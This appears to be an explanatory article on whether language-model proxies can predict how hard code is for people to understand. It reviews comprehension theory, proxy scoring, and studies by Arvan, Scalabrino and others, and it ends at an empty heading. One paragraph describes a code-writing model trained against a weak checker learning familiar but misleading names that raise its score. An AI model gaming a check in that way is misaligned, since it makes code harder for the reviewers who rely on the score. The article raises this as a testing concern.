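# Can language models predict how hard code is for people to understand?

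## Human readers, model readers and what would count as prediction

Code comprehension is the work a person does to find out what a piece of source code computes and, often, what its author wanted it to compute. *Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) cites one study in which 18 developers spent about 70 percent of their time on it, and another in which 78 professionals at two Chinese companies spent about 58 percent. Comprehensibility, or understandability, is the corresponding property of the code. One snippet (a short piece of code, usually a single function or method) is more comprehensible than another if people can work out what it does with less effort or fewer mistakes.

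Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers give people a task, such as predicting what a function will print, and record a stand-in for understanding: an answer time, a share of correct answers, a rating, an eye movement or a brain response. Collecting these measures is slow. To study eight snippets, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, took five senior engineers through three rounds of ranking and gave comprehension tasks to 44 undergraduates. About nine in ten studies in the field recruit students, largely because students are cheap and available. Data from model readers is easier to collect. In *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) had each of nine language models summarise every snippet in their collection 50 times.

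The need for quick estimates of how hard code is to understand has grown because models now write much of the code that people review. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into production as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The share across the industry is unknown.

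Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used activity records from 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI coding agents with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Agents raised the number of lines written by 30 percent and the number of pull requests (bundles of changes submitted for review) by 23 percent, but completed software work did not rise significantly. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. These results show a review bottleneck, but they are not yet evidence that the code was harder to read, since buggier code would produce the same pattern. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey that bears more directly on comprehension, in which only 26 percent of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written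 ones. However, confidence is a weak guide to understanding, and the survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review.

A model proxy is a number or label taken from a language model's behaviour and used to estimate how hard code is for people to understand. With a good proxy, a team could flag difficult code before a reviewer opened it, and an AI developer could check whether a new model writes code that people can follow. Whether any proxy is good enough depends partly on how people read code.

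### How people read code

Most theories of comprehension start from a mental model, the reader's internal picture of the program, which grows and changes during reading. Shneiderman and Mayer (1979), in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, described how readers might build this model from the bottom up, starting from the lines of code. They adopted the psychologist George Miller's estimate that short-term memory holds about seven chunks, a chunk being anything a person can treat as one item. In their account, a reader recognises what a group of statements does, holds the group as one chunk, and joins chunks into larger ones until they cover the whole program. They denied that people understand or memorise a program line by line.

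Their best evidence came from a memory test. Seventy-nine people, from non-programmers to experienced professionals, tried to memorise two FORTRAN listings of about 20 statements and write them down again. One listing was a working program and the other was a different program with its lines shuffled. The non-programmers did about equally badly on both. The professionals did badly on the shuffled listing and very well on the working one, where their mistakes tended to keep the meaning, such as changing the order of some statements or renaming a variable throughout. They seem to have remembered what the program did and rebuilt the text from that. One program may have been harder to memorise than the other, but that would not explain why only the experienced readers gained from the proper order.

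In Ruven Brooks's theory, published in 1978 and elaborated in 1983, people read a program from the top down. They guess early what the program is for, then look for signs in the code, which Brooks called beacons, that confirm the guess or suggest a better one. A beacon can be a function name such as `binarysearch` or a familiar pattern of statements, such as the three assignments that swap two values. On this theory, a reader stays stuck on a snippet for a long time because no good guess has come to mind.

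People appear to read code in more than one way. Wyrich's history of the field describes experiments in which expert programmers worked out the order of execution before the purpose, and others in which they worked mainly from guesses and turned to individual statements when a guess failed. Readers also skip what they do not need, so someone looking for a bug builds a different mental model from someone who has to explain the whole function.

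Expertise changes both routes. In *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002) showed 45 programmers single lines of code and asked how likely each was to come from a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. The line `mid := (high + low) div 2` got higher ratings than `m := (x + y) div 2`, which performs the same calculation with uninformative names. The most advanced programmers were the most sceptical that a related line with uninformative names came from a binary search, probably because they had seen similar code in other kinds of program. In an eye-tracking experiment with 19 people, experienced readers concentrated on the important parts of the program, while novices with one semester of programming hardly distinguished between the parts. Both experiments used small samples and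 a single textbook algorithm, but the result fits the shuffled-program test, because experts gain most from familiar structure and so lose most when it is missing.

Some readers find a given snippet harder than others do, so Rong and colleagues treat understandability as a relation between a reader and a piece of code. A proxy that matches how hard second-year students find a snippet could be wrong about how hard it is for the senior engineer who has to approve the change.

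### Four kinds of model proxy

The simplest proxy uses the probabilities that a language model assigns while reading. Models process text in tokens, which are words, symbols or fragments of words. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ P(token | context)

A token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. After `for (int i = 0; i < n;`, a model will give `i++` a high probability, so `i--` would have a high surprisal there. The perplexity of a passage is 2 raised to its average surprisal or, equivalently, the inverse of the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have an average surprisal of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4.

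Another proxy is the model's score on comprehension questions. The model reads the snippet and answers the kind of question a researcher would ask a person, such as what the function returns for an empty list. If it gets two out of three right, the snippet scores 0.67. Someone has to write the questions and correct answers for every new snippet, which offsets some of the effort saved by not testing people.

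Consistency of repeated summaries avoids that work. The model describes the snippet's purpose several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and a program measures how similar the descriptions are. Rong and colleagues average the similarity over all pairs. For k summaries s₁ to sₖ and a similarity function M, the score is

SSC = (2 / (k(k − 1))) × the sum of M(sᵢ, sⱼ) over all pairs with i < j

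where SSC stands for semantic self-consistency. Suppose two summaries describe a sorting function and a third describes the removal of duplicates. If the similarities are 0.9 for the matching pair and 0.3 for each of the others, the score is 0.5. A low score is supposed to mean that the model has no stable reading of the code.

Finally, researchers can ask a model directly to rate a function's readability out of 5, or to pick which of two functions a colleague would find easier. There is some reason to prefer the comparison. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) hypothesizes that exact values of human measures are too unstable for models to learn well, and finds that models are better at learning to predict which of two snippets is easier. Arvan and colleagues similarly argue that two people may mean different things by a 4 and still agree on which snippet is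 harder.

Surprisal measures how unusual the text is, question scores measure how well the model answers, and a rating may reflect what the training data contained about good style more than any difficulty the model had with the snippet. If one of these proxies agrees with people, that is no evidence that the others do.

### Why use a weak model at all?

Here, a weak model is one less capable than the model that wrote the code, or than the best model available. If a very capable model reads the code and answers every question about every snippet correctly, all the snippets get the same score, so the scores can't separate easy code from hard code. A weaker model can be more useful as the reader because it still makes mistakes, so its scores vary between snippets, and they might vary in the same places as people's scores. It also takes little enough compute to run on every change.

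Rong and colleagues gave models the same multiple-choice questions that people had answered. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reached the pass mark on 96.5 percent of the cases that people had understood. The reported precision implies that it also passed about 94 percent of the cases that people had failed, so it was almost no use for telling the two apart. StarCoder2-15B, a much weaker open model, was often wrong, as the argument for using weak models as readers requires. But the variation in its scores was unrelated to human understanding, since it passed 10.5 percent of the cases people had understood and, by the same calculation, about 11 percent of the others.

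Some model errors have no human counterpart. In the same experiment, GPT-4 chose some answer positions more often than others, even though the researchers had rotated the correct answer through all of them. Models also produced summaries that were all wrong but agreed closely with one another, which earns a high score when comprehension is measured by consistency. Conversely, a person with room for about seven chunks in working memory might lose track of a fifth variable, while a language model need not, because it has the whole text of a short snippet available at every step.

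A weak model also differs from a novice programmer. It has trained on far more code than any person has read, and it may recognise beacons that a student would miss but fail to work through a loop that the student could trace on paper. There is still some reason to expect models to predict human difficulty, because training on human-written code teaches them to expect the names and patterns that experts look for. A shuffled program should be hard for a model to predict, just as it was hard for the professionals. How far this applies to ordinary code is an empirical question.

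### Ranking, locating and surviving optimisation

People who say that a model "predicts" human difficulty may have any of three claims in mind, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the proxy ranks snippets by difficulty as people do. The test compares the ordering given by a human measure with the ordering given by the proxy score. A matching order is enough to decide which of twenty pull requests should go to the most experienced reviewer, but it does not show that the proxy responds to whatever makes the code hard. Long functions take people longer to read and also have higher total surprisal simply because they contain more tokens, so the proxy could agree with the human measure because both track length. A fair test therefore checks whether the proxy matches the human ordering better than a simple baseline such as line count.

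A more demanding claim is that the proxy locates the part of a snippet that confuses people. Testing this requires comparing lines or tokens within one snippet against equally fine-grained human evidence, such as where readers' eyes rest or return, or which of two nearly identical versions people misread. Surprisal suits this test because every token has its own value. A question score or consistency score is a single number for the whole snippet, so finding which part mattered would require rewriting parts of the code and measuring again. A proxy such as line count can rank snippets well without locating the confusing part. A model might also pick out the odd expression in each function but fail to tell which function is harder overall.

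The third claim is that the proxy still works when somebody optimises code against it, for instance by training a code-writing model to satisfy a weak checker. The first two claims concern code that was not written to score well on the proxy, whereas optimisation may favour whatever raises the score most easily. Names are a plausible weak point. Shneiderman and Mayer found that students understood programs better when the variable names were meaningful, so a proxy that rewards familiar names would probably predict how well people understand ordinary code. A model trained to raise the score could then learn to use familiar but misleading names, raising the score while making the code harder for people to understand. Even a high correlation on existing code cannot rule this out, so testing the claim requires optimising code against the proxy and then asking people to read the result.

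### Scoring a proxy on ten snippets

Suppose researchers have tested people on ten snippets. They measure each snippet's actual understandability, the share of questions about its behaviour that readers answer correctly, and label the snippet "understood" if the share is at least half. Call the snippets A to J, from best understood to worst. Only A to F meet this threshold, so the base rate, the share of snippets labelled "understood", is 0.6. Suppose also that a proxy ranks the snippets, easiest first, as A, C, B, G, D, E, H, F, J, I.

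Rank correlation compares the two complete orderings. Spearman's version takes the difference d between each snippet's two ranks and computes 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of snippets. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Here the squared differences add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/990, or 0.88. Nearly half of that 20 comes from snippet G, which the proxy ranks three places too high. The sign flips for a measure such as perplexity, where a high value is supposed to mean hard code. With only ten snippets, unrelated orderings produce a correlation beyond ±0.65 about one time in twenty.

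AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses only the labels. It is the probability that the proxy scores a random understood snippet above a random one that people did not understand. There are 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The proxy wrongly puts G above D, E and F, and H above F, so it orders 20 pairs correctly, and its AUC is 20/24, or 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. AUC ignores the order within each group, so it can differ from rank correlation. A proxy that put all six understood snippets above the other four, but reversed the order inside both groups, would have a perfect AUC of 1 but a rank correlation of 0.45.

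F1 needs a yes-or-no answer, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off above which the proxy's answer counts as "understood". Precision is the share of those "understood" answers that are right. Recall is the share of the truly understood snippets that the proxy labels correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it moves with the cut-off even though the proxy's ordering stays the same:

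| Snippets labelled "understood" | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy's top three | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| The proxy's top six | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The proxy's top eight | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| All ten, without reading them | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last row is the one to remember when reading results in this field. A predictor that always answers "understood" finds every understood snippet, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the base rate p, because that is the share of its answers that happen to be right. Therefore

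F1 = (2 × p × 1) / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

which for p = 0.6 is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. Its AUC is 0.5, because every snippet gets the same score, all 24 pairs are ties, and a tie counts as half. Answering at random does worse on F1. If a predictor says "understood" for a random fraction q of the snippets, its precision is still about p and its recall about q, so its F1 is about 2pq/(p + q), which rises with q and is highest when q is 1. The constant answer is thus the best that a predictor can expect to do on F1 without looking at the code.

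An F1 of 0.75 on these ten snippets would be no better than a constant answer's. The formula gives the constant answer an F1 of 0.67 at a base rate of 0.5, 0.73 at 0.57 and 0.90 at 0.82, so the same F1 can be impressive on one dataset and worse than a constant answer's on another. A low F1 doesn't necessarily mean that a proxy is useless. The proxy in the top row of the table is informative about what people understand, and its F1 is below the constant answer's only because its cut-off is too strict.

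## Which measurements of human understanding agree with expert judgment

When researchers evaluate a model proxy with a score such as AUC, they treat the human labels as correct. If a human measure ranks the wrong snippets as hard, a proxy that agrees with it reproduces the mistake. Researchers therefore need to check the human measures before using them to evaluate a proxy.

Each measure of human understanding combines a task, such as predicting a snippet's output, with a recorded quantity, such as the time readers take or the share who get it right. Two quantities from the same task can rank the same snippets differently. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022), a review by Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, sorts the tasks into four groups: giving information about the code, giving an opinion of it, debugging it and maintaining it. Arvan and colleagues updated the review's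 counts to March 2026. People answered comprehension questions in 37 studies, predicted output in 30, summarised code in 25 and rated its comprehensibility in 13. Studies most often recorded correctness (80 studies), followed by time (50), ratings (37) and physiological measures such as eye movements and brain activity (30).

Comprehension questions can test very different things. Arvan and colleagues collected 111 of them from earlier papers. In 34, the reader has to run the code mentally, for example to find the final value of a variable. Another 30 are about syntax, such as how many loops the code has. In 27, the question is what the program or part of it is for, and 15 are about relationships within the program, such as whether one variable affects another. The other five fit none of these classes.

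In a 2022 guide to the pitfalls of comprehension experiments, Feitelson ranks tasks by how much understanding they need. A reader can find a syntax error without knowing what the code does. Predicting output requires understanding each statement but not the whole program, because a reader can trace the execution line by line. Someone who says that a loop divides a number by every smaller number and checks the remainders has described the code accurately. To understand it in Feitelson's sense, they must also see that it tests whether the number is prime. On this account, a summary should reveal more about understanding than an output question. Feitelson also notes that hardly anyone had tested which tasks measure understanding well.

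### Five engineers rank eight methods

Arvan and colleagues compared human measures against a standard of difficulty that did not depend on any of them, which was agreement among experienced engineers. They took eight methods from large open-source Java projects. Each had 18 to 22 lines, so length could explain little of the difference in difficulty, and used only Java's standard types, so nobody needed to know the project. They removed the explanatory comments but kept the original names. In the engineers' final ranking, the easiest method checks whether a project name is valid. One of the hardest is `atan2`, which computes an angle from two coordinates. Its first condition is `n != n`, which is true only when `n` is NaN (not a number).

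The five engineers used the Delphi method, a procedure for reaching a group judgment among experts when no objective answer exists. In the first round, each engineer described what every code method did, ranked the eight from easiest to hardest, with ties allowed, and gave reasons. In the second, they read an anonymous summary of where their rankings conflicted and why, and could revise their rankings. In the third, they discussed the remaining conflicts in a moderated forum and could revise again. They stayed anonymous throughout, so the one vice president among them could not use seniority to sway the others.

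The eight snippets make 28 pairs. The engineers disagreed on 13 of these pairs after the first round, 10 after the second and 4 after the third. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Arvan and colleagues then averaged the five final rankings into one.

### Time, ratings, summaries and syntax

The 44 students had programmed in Java for about three years on average. Each student read all eight methods in a separate random order, with the code on screen throughout. For each method, they described what it did, predicted its output for a given input, answered a question about its syntax, and rated on five-point scales how well they had understood it and how difficult the task was. A timer recorded how long each step took.

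These tasks and quantities gave 14 measures. For each one, Arvan and colleagues averaged the students' values for every snippet, ranked the snippets, and compared the result with the engineers' ranking using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The version they used, τ-b, also adjusts for ties. Kendall's correlation is usually lower than Spearman's on the same data. For example, the invented ten-snippet proxy with a Spearman correlation of 0.88 has a Kendall correlation of 0.73. In the results below, a positive value means the measure tends to agree with the engineers about which snippets are harder.

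| Task | Quantity | Correlation with the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Time | 0.86 |
| Predict the output | Time, correct answers only | 0.79 |
| Describe what the method does | Time | 0.71 |
| Rate the difficulty of the task | Rating | 0.64 |
| Rate own comprehension | Rating | 0.50 |
| Read the method before any question | Time | 0.50 |
| Rate the difficulty of the task | Time | 0.18 |
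| Answer a syntax question | Time | −0.21 |
| Answer a syntax question | Correctness | −0.37 |

The time students took to predict a snippet's output ordered 26 of the 28 pairs the same way the engineers did. Correctness agreed with the engineers less well than time did, both for output questions and for descriptions. One likely reason is that a right-or-wrong mark doesn't record how hard a student had to work for the answer. If nine in ten students answer correctly on each of two snippets, the snippets look equally easy even when one took twice as long.

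Another problem with summaries is that somebody has to grade them. Two researchers graded each description out of 5 and agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The grades correlated weakly with the engineers' ranking, although the time spent writing the descriptions correlated well with it. *A Facet-Based Perspective on Code Comprehension Task Design for Empirical Research* (Bartl, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble with free-text answers, because students gave reasonable responses that the researchers had not anticipated.

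Students tended to answer syntax questions slightly faster and more accurately on the snippets that the engineers found harder. This is plausible because a reader can pick out the conditions in `atan2` without knowing any trigonometry. The result undermines some earlier findings. Arvan and colleagues cite an experiment on richer ways of displaying code, which measured comprehension by how quickly and accurately developers answered yes-or-no questions about code structure. The richer displays may have helped developers find things in the code without helping them understand it.

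It is less clear whether ratings agree with expert judgment. Arvan and colleagues list them in their introduction among the measures that correlate weakly with expert consensus, but the difficulty rating matched the engineers' order on 23 pairs, only three fewer than the best measure. Feitelson objects that a rating mixes the difficulty of the code with the reader's own idea of what understanding means. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”*, cite several experiments in which people's ratings of readability did not match how well they had understood the code.

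### What eight snippets can settle

With eight snippets, a Kendall correlation must be at least 0.643 to be significant at the 5 percent level in a two-sided test, according to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values for Kendall's Rank Correlation Coefficient*. The difficulty rating only just reaches this threshold, while the comprehension rating and reading time fall short. Testing 14 measures also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. The strict Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to allow for this, and only the top result of 0.86 then passes.

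The order of the measures is even less certain. On one pair of snippets, two engineers ranked the first as harder, two ranked the second as harder, and the fifth called it a tie, so the pair's order in the combined ranking is arbitrary. Swapping the two snippets would change the correlation of any measure without ties by 0.07, which equals the gap between the top two measures. So the evidence that output time beats syntax questions is much stronger than the evidence that it beats ratings.

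Each snippet also had only one output question and one syntax question. The researchers picked these at random from candidates that ChatGPT had drafted and they had checked. The choice of question could greatly affect how hard a snippet looked. In `atan2`, for example, the function returns much earlier when `x` is positive than when `x` is zero. A task can also easily fail to test what it was meant to test. Bartl and colleagues carefully designed 12 comprehension tasks, tried them on 34 people, and found that ten needed revision. Many of the tasks meant to test a grasp of the whole program instead led people to work through the details.

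Arvan and colleagues address some of these worries with further checks. The pattern of strong and weak measures stayed much the same when they combined the engineers' rankings in other ways, used each engineer's ranking separately, and compared the 37 students at one university with the seven at the other. Correlations for individual students were lower and more varied, but the measures kept roughly the same order. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on a few unusual people, but they can't show that it would hold for other code, because they all use the same eight methods.

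Results for comprehension time vary a lot between sets of code. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (2020) compared Cognitive Complexity, a score computed from the code's structure, with comprehension times for 327 snippets from nine studies. The average correlation was 0.54, but correlations in individual studies ranged from −0.03 to 0.94.

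A deeper objection is that the engineers' ranking is itself an opinion about which methods are difficult. Nobody tested whether the engineers made more mistakes on the methods they ranked as harder. Their agreement also grew as they read one another's arguments, so the five final rankings are not independent. Arvan and colleagues accept that the ranking is imperfect and that another panel might produce a different one. They defend it as a practical reference point where no objective measure exists, and they note that the anonymous procedure limits the influence of status.

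The results give some reason to agree with them. The time students spent working out an answer matched the engineers' ranking best, slightly better than the students' ratings did. If the ranking reflected only shared opinions about what difficult code looks like, the ratings should have matched it best. The margin is too small to settle the matter, but a ranking unrelated to the effort of understanding would be unlikely to agree with those times on 26 of 28 pairs.

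### Students and professionals

Arvan and colleagues deliberately took the measures from students and the standard from professionals. They considered giving both groups the same tasks and comparing their scores, but rejected this because two groups can agree on a measure that is wrong for both. They conclude that researchers can keep recruiting students as long as they choose the right measure.

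That conclusion is fair for output time, where students' behaviour matched professional judgment. The low correlations are harder to interpret because the engineers never answered the syntax questions, so the results can't show whether those questions are a bad measure for everyone or only for students.

Direct comparisons of students and professionals have given mixed results. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) describes an experiment with software diagrams in which professionals were more accurate, although students were faster at a given level of accuracy. In another experiment, on writing tests before code, the two groups behaved similarly. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), an earlier version of Feitelson's guide, calls the division between students and professionals "overly simplistic",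 since some students already have jobs and those about to graduate are very similar to novice professionals. More than a third of the students in Arvan and colleagues' study were in their fourth year, so the study's results may not apply to beginners.

Reading time is hard to interpret because a slow reader may just be careful. Chin and Holmes point to research in which professionals took longer than students to understand code but also performed better, and to other experiments in which time did not correspond to correctness. This matters less in Arvan and colleagues' study because every student read all eight snippets, so a slow student added time to each one. It would matter much more if different people read different snippets, because a snippet could look hard only because careful readers happened to get it.

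Practice also affects time. Students spent about 16 seconds less on each successive snippet, so they spent nearly two minutes less on the eighth than on the first, with no clear change in accuracy. The random order spread this effect across the snippets, whereas a fixed order would have made the last snippet look easier than it was.

### Checking a model against people

Whether a model proxy appears to work can depend on which human measure it is compared with. A proxy that ranked the eight methods exactly as the engineers did would have a correlation of 0.86 with the students' output times, 0.50 with their ratings of their own comprehension, and −0.37 with their correctness on syntax questions. A researcher who had collected only the syntax answers would therefore reject it.

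A poor measure of understanding can also make a proxy look better than it is. If students and a model both rate a method as easy because its names look familiar, their ratings will agree even if the students didn't understand the method. Correctness is a safer measure than ratings, but it depends on the questions. For example, one dataset of 50 Java methods uses questions about the meaning of a variable name or the purpose of a call, and Feitelson doubts that answering these shows full understanding of the code.

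Time was the measure that agreed best with the engineers' judgments, but it has no obvious equivalent in a model's answer. Researchers can easily get a model to give a rating or an answer they can mark. The seconds it takes, however, depend on the hardware and on how many tokens it writes, and a model that answers with a single number does about as much computation for an easy function as for a hard one of the same length. Training a model on human behaviour has not yet solved this problem. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur, a language model trained on data from 160 psychology experiments, on nine comprehension studies. Centaur predicted people's responses better than the model it was built from, but those responses were answers and ratings, not times.

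The nearest candidate is the length of the reasoning that some models write before they answer. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) measured it on 50 programming problems, each in an original version and four obfuscated versions that do the same thing but are deliberately harder to read. Models wrote more on the problems they got wrong more often, with a correlation of −0.52 between length and accuracy, so length seems to reflect what is difficult for the model.

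The match with people was weaker. The models' reasoning generally grew longer as the obfuscation got heavier. In an earlier experiment with 50 students, answer times rose sharply when uninformative names replaced meaningful ones, then stayed flat when the control flow was scrambled too. Le and colleagues compared averages for each level of obfuscation, and the students had worked on different programs, so these data can't show whether the particular snippets that slow people down also make a model write more.

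## Fifty Java methods and the failure of code metrics

Before language models could read code, researchers tried to estimate its difficulty with metrics, numbers a program computes from the source text, such as the count of lines or branches. Metrics take almost no computing power, so a language model's estimate is worth having only if it predicts human difficulty better than they do. In the best-known test of metrics, *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019), Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues compared 121 of them with how well 63 people understood 50 Java methods. No single metric came close to predicting people's understanding. Other researchers have since reused the data, for example to train predictors and test language models.

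The methods came from ten open-source projects, including the K9 mail client and the machine-learning toolkit Weka. Scalabrino and colleagues kept only methods of 30 to 70 lines, not counting blank lines and comments. They then picked five per project by repeatedly choosing the method whose metric values were furthest from those of the methods already chosen. This made the test fairer to the metrics, since no metric can separate methods that all have similar values. However, limiting the range of lengths made any effect of length harder to detect.

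Of the 63 readers, 50 were students, most of them studying for a Bachelor's degree, and 13 were professional developers. Each received eight methods, but some people stopped early, so the study produced 444 evaluations, each by one person of one method. Readers could open the classes that the method used and search the web. They then pressed either "I understood the method" or "I cannot understand the method". Those who said they understood it answered three questions without being able to see the code. The questions were about what a name meant, what a call to a method in the same project was for, and why the code used some external component, such as Java's standard interface to databases.

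These steps gave several human measures. Perceived understandability is whether the reader claimed to understand the method. Time is the number of seconds before that claim, so it does not exist for readers who gave up. Actual understandability is here one reader's share of correct answers, or zero for someone who gave up. With a 50 percent cut-off, a reader passes by answering at least two questions correctly. Scalabrino and colleagues call an evaluation deceptive when the reader claimed to understand but failed the cut-off. They also combined correctness with speed:

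timed actual understandability = actual understandability × (1 − time / longest time for that method)

A reader who answers two of the three questions correctly after 60 seconds, when the slowest reader took 240, scores 0.67 × 0.75, or 0.5.

Readers claimed to understand the code in nearly 70 percent of evaluations but passed the cut-off in only about half, so more than a quarter of their claims were wrong by this standard. A model that always predicts "understood" would have an F1 of about 0.82 if scored on what readers claimed, and about 0.67 if scored on whether they passed the cut-off.

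People can answer the questions partly from background knowledge, not only from understanding the method. Someone who works with databases, for example, may know what a database call is for before reading the method. The answers therefore depend more on the reader, and less on the code, than they might in a task such as predicting the output.

### Two ways of counting branches

Of the 121 metrics, 105 describe the code, 11 describe its documentation, and 5 describe the reader's experience or how widely other programmers use the same libraries. The code metrics range from line counts to the score of a readability model trained on human ratings.

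Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of linearly independent paths through a function. For ordinary code, this number equals one plus the number of decision points. In 2017 the company SonarSource introduced Cognitive Complexity, a metric meant to reflect how hard code is to understand. It adds one for each break in straight-line flow, such as a loop or a condition, and more if the break is nested inside another. Scalabrino and colleagues tested cyclomatic complexity but not Cognitive Complexity.

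The function below returns the first value in a list that repeats an earlier one, or −1 if there is none. The comments show how much each line adds to the two totals.

```java
int firstRepeat(int[] values) {
    for (int i = 0; i < values.length; i++) {  // cyclomatic 1, cognitive 1
        for (int j = 0; j < i; j++) {          // cyclomatic 1, cognitive 2
            if (values[i] == values[j]) {      // cyclomatic 1, cognitive 3
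                return values[i];
            }
        }
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The cyclomatic complexity is 1 + 3, or 4, and the Cognitive Complexity is 1 + 2 + 3, or 6. Three `if` statements in a row would also have a cyclomatic complexity of 4, but their Cognitive Complexity would be only 3. A `switch` statement with three cases would have a cyclomatic complexity of 4 and a Cognitive Complexity of 1. Cognitive Complexity thus rates nesting as harder to understand than a plain list of alternatives. Neither metric depends on names, so renaming the function to `sortValues` would mislead readers without changing either score.

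### Weak correlations that became weaker

Scalabrino and colleagues dropped two metrics that were zero for every method and one metric from each pair of near duplicates, which left 73. They computed Kendall's correlation between each remaining metric and each human measure, and treated any correlation with an absolute value below 0.1 as no correlation. Their first version of the study, published in 2017, had 324 evaluations from 46 readers, and similar pruning left 74 metrics.

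| Human measure | Metrics above 0.1 in 2017 | Metrics above 0.1 in 2019 | Strongest in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understandability | 9 | 8 | Longest line (−0.13), years of Java (0.13) |
| Time | 10 | 1 | Irregularity of conditions (0.11) |
| Actual understandability | 8 | 13 | Textual coherence (−0.16) |
| Timed actual understandability | 16 | 13 | Irregularity of conditions (−0.16) |
| Deceptiveness | not tested | 2 | Layout of literal values (0.11) |

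The irregularity metric uses a Fourier transform to capture how unevenly conditions are spread over the lines. Textual coherence measures how much vocabulary the blocks of a method share. Its correlation has the wrong sign, since readers understood the more coherent methods slightly less well. Even a correlation of 0.16 is of little practical use. Ignoring ties, a metric with that correlation puts about 58 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent by chance. In the 2019 data, 51 of the 73 metrics did not reach a correlation of 0.1 with any human measure.

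Ten metrics correlated with time in 2017, but only one did in 2019, after the data had grown by about a third. This suggests that most of the 2017 correlations with time were noise. Readers with more years of programming took longer in 2017, with a correlation of 0.16, but in 2019 that correlation was below 0.1. This weakens Chin and Holmes's claim, based on these two papers, that professionals take longer than students to understand code.

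A metric can give a low score to code that people understand. One Weka method creates an OK button and a Cancel button and defines what each does. The readability model gave it 0.14 out of 1, but everyone who read it claimed to understand it, and on average they answered about two of the three questions correctly. The names `okBut` and `cancelBut` probably told readers what the method was for before they had studied its nested blocks. Short, well-named code can also be hard to understand. Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of four such lines that fetch a browser cookie and attach it to a request. A reader who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might return nothing or throw an error.

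### Differences between readers

Scalabrino and colleagues attribute much of the metrics' failure to differences between readers. Actual understandability had an average variance of 0.13 among people who read the same method and 0.12 among the methods that one person read. They conclude that understanding depends slightly more on the developer than on the code. But the difference is only 0.01, and both figures also include variation from luck and from which readers happened to know which library. A variance of 0.13 is a standard deviation of 0.36, or about one question out of three, so one person's result on one method is hard to predict from any information.

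Five experienced developers disagreed in interviews about how understandable the same code was. Four did not understand the method with the lowest average score in the main study, yet two of the five called it understandable. On another method, one developer said the nested conditions were simple enough to follow, while another said the nesting made the code hard to understand. All five mentioned the quality of names at some point, but only two mentioned nesting.

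This variation affects how to interpret the correlations, because Scalabrino and colleagues computed them over single evaluations. A code metric has one value per method, so it can't account for differences between readers of the same method. Suppose that differences between methods make up a tenth of the variation in results, and that nine people read each method. A metric that captured those differences perfectly would have a Pearson correlation of 0.32 with single results, but 0.71 with each method's average.

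The study is therefore good evidence that metrics can't predict whether a particular person will understand a particular method, but it is weaker evidence on whether metrics can rank methods by average difficulty.

### Combining the metrics

In 2018, Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the 2017 data to see whether a combination of metrics could predict understanding where single metrics had failed. They used LASSO regression, which fits many features at once and drops those that add little. According to Scalabrino and colleagues, the resulting classifier had an AUC of 0.64 for predicting who would pass the 50 percent cut-off. Trockman and colleagues took this as a sign that a useful metric was possible but would need more data.

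Scalabrino and colleagues raised the AUC to 0.72 with the larger dataset and several kinds of machine learning. Their best classifier still mislabelled a third of the evaluations, while always giving the same answer would have mislabelled about half. Models that predicted actual understandability were wrong by about one question on average, and models that predicted time were wrong by about two minutes, when the average reader took 2 minutes 23 seconds.

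Even 0.72 may overstate how well the metrics work. Scalabrino and colleagues tested each prediction with a model trained on all the other evaluations, including those of about eight other people who had read the same method. A method's metric values nearly identify it, so a model could learn how people had done on that method without learning anything that applies to new code. Holding out every evaluation of a method at once would prevent this. Years of Java experience was also among the selected features for five of the six human measures, so some of the models' success may come from information about the reader.

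### Complexity predicts time better than correctness

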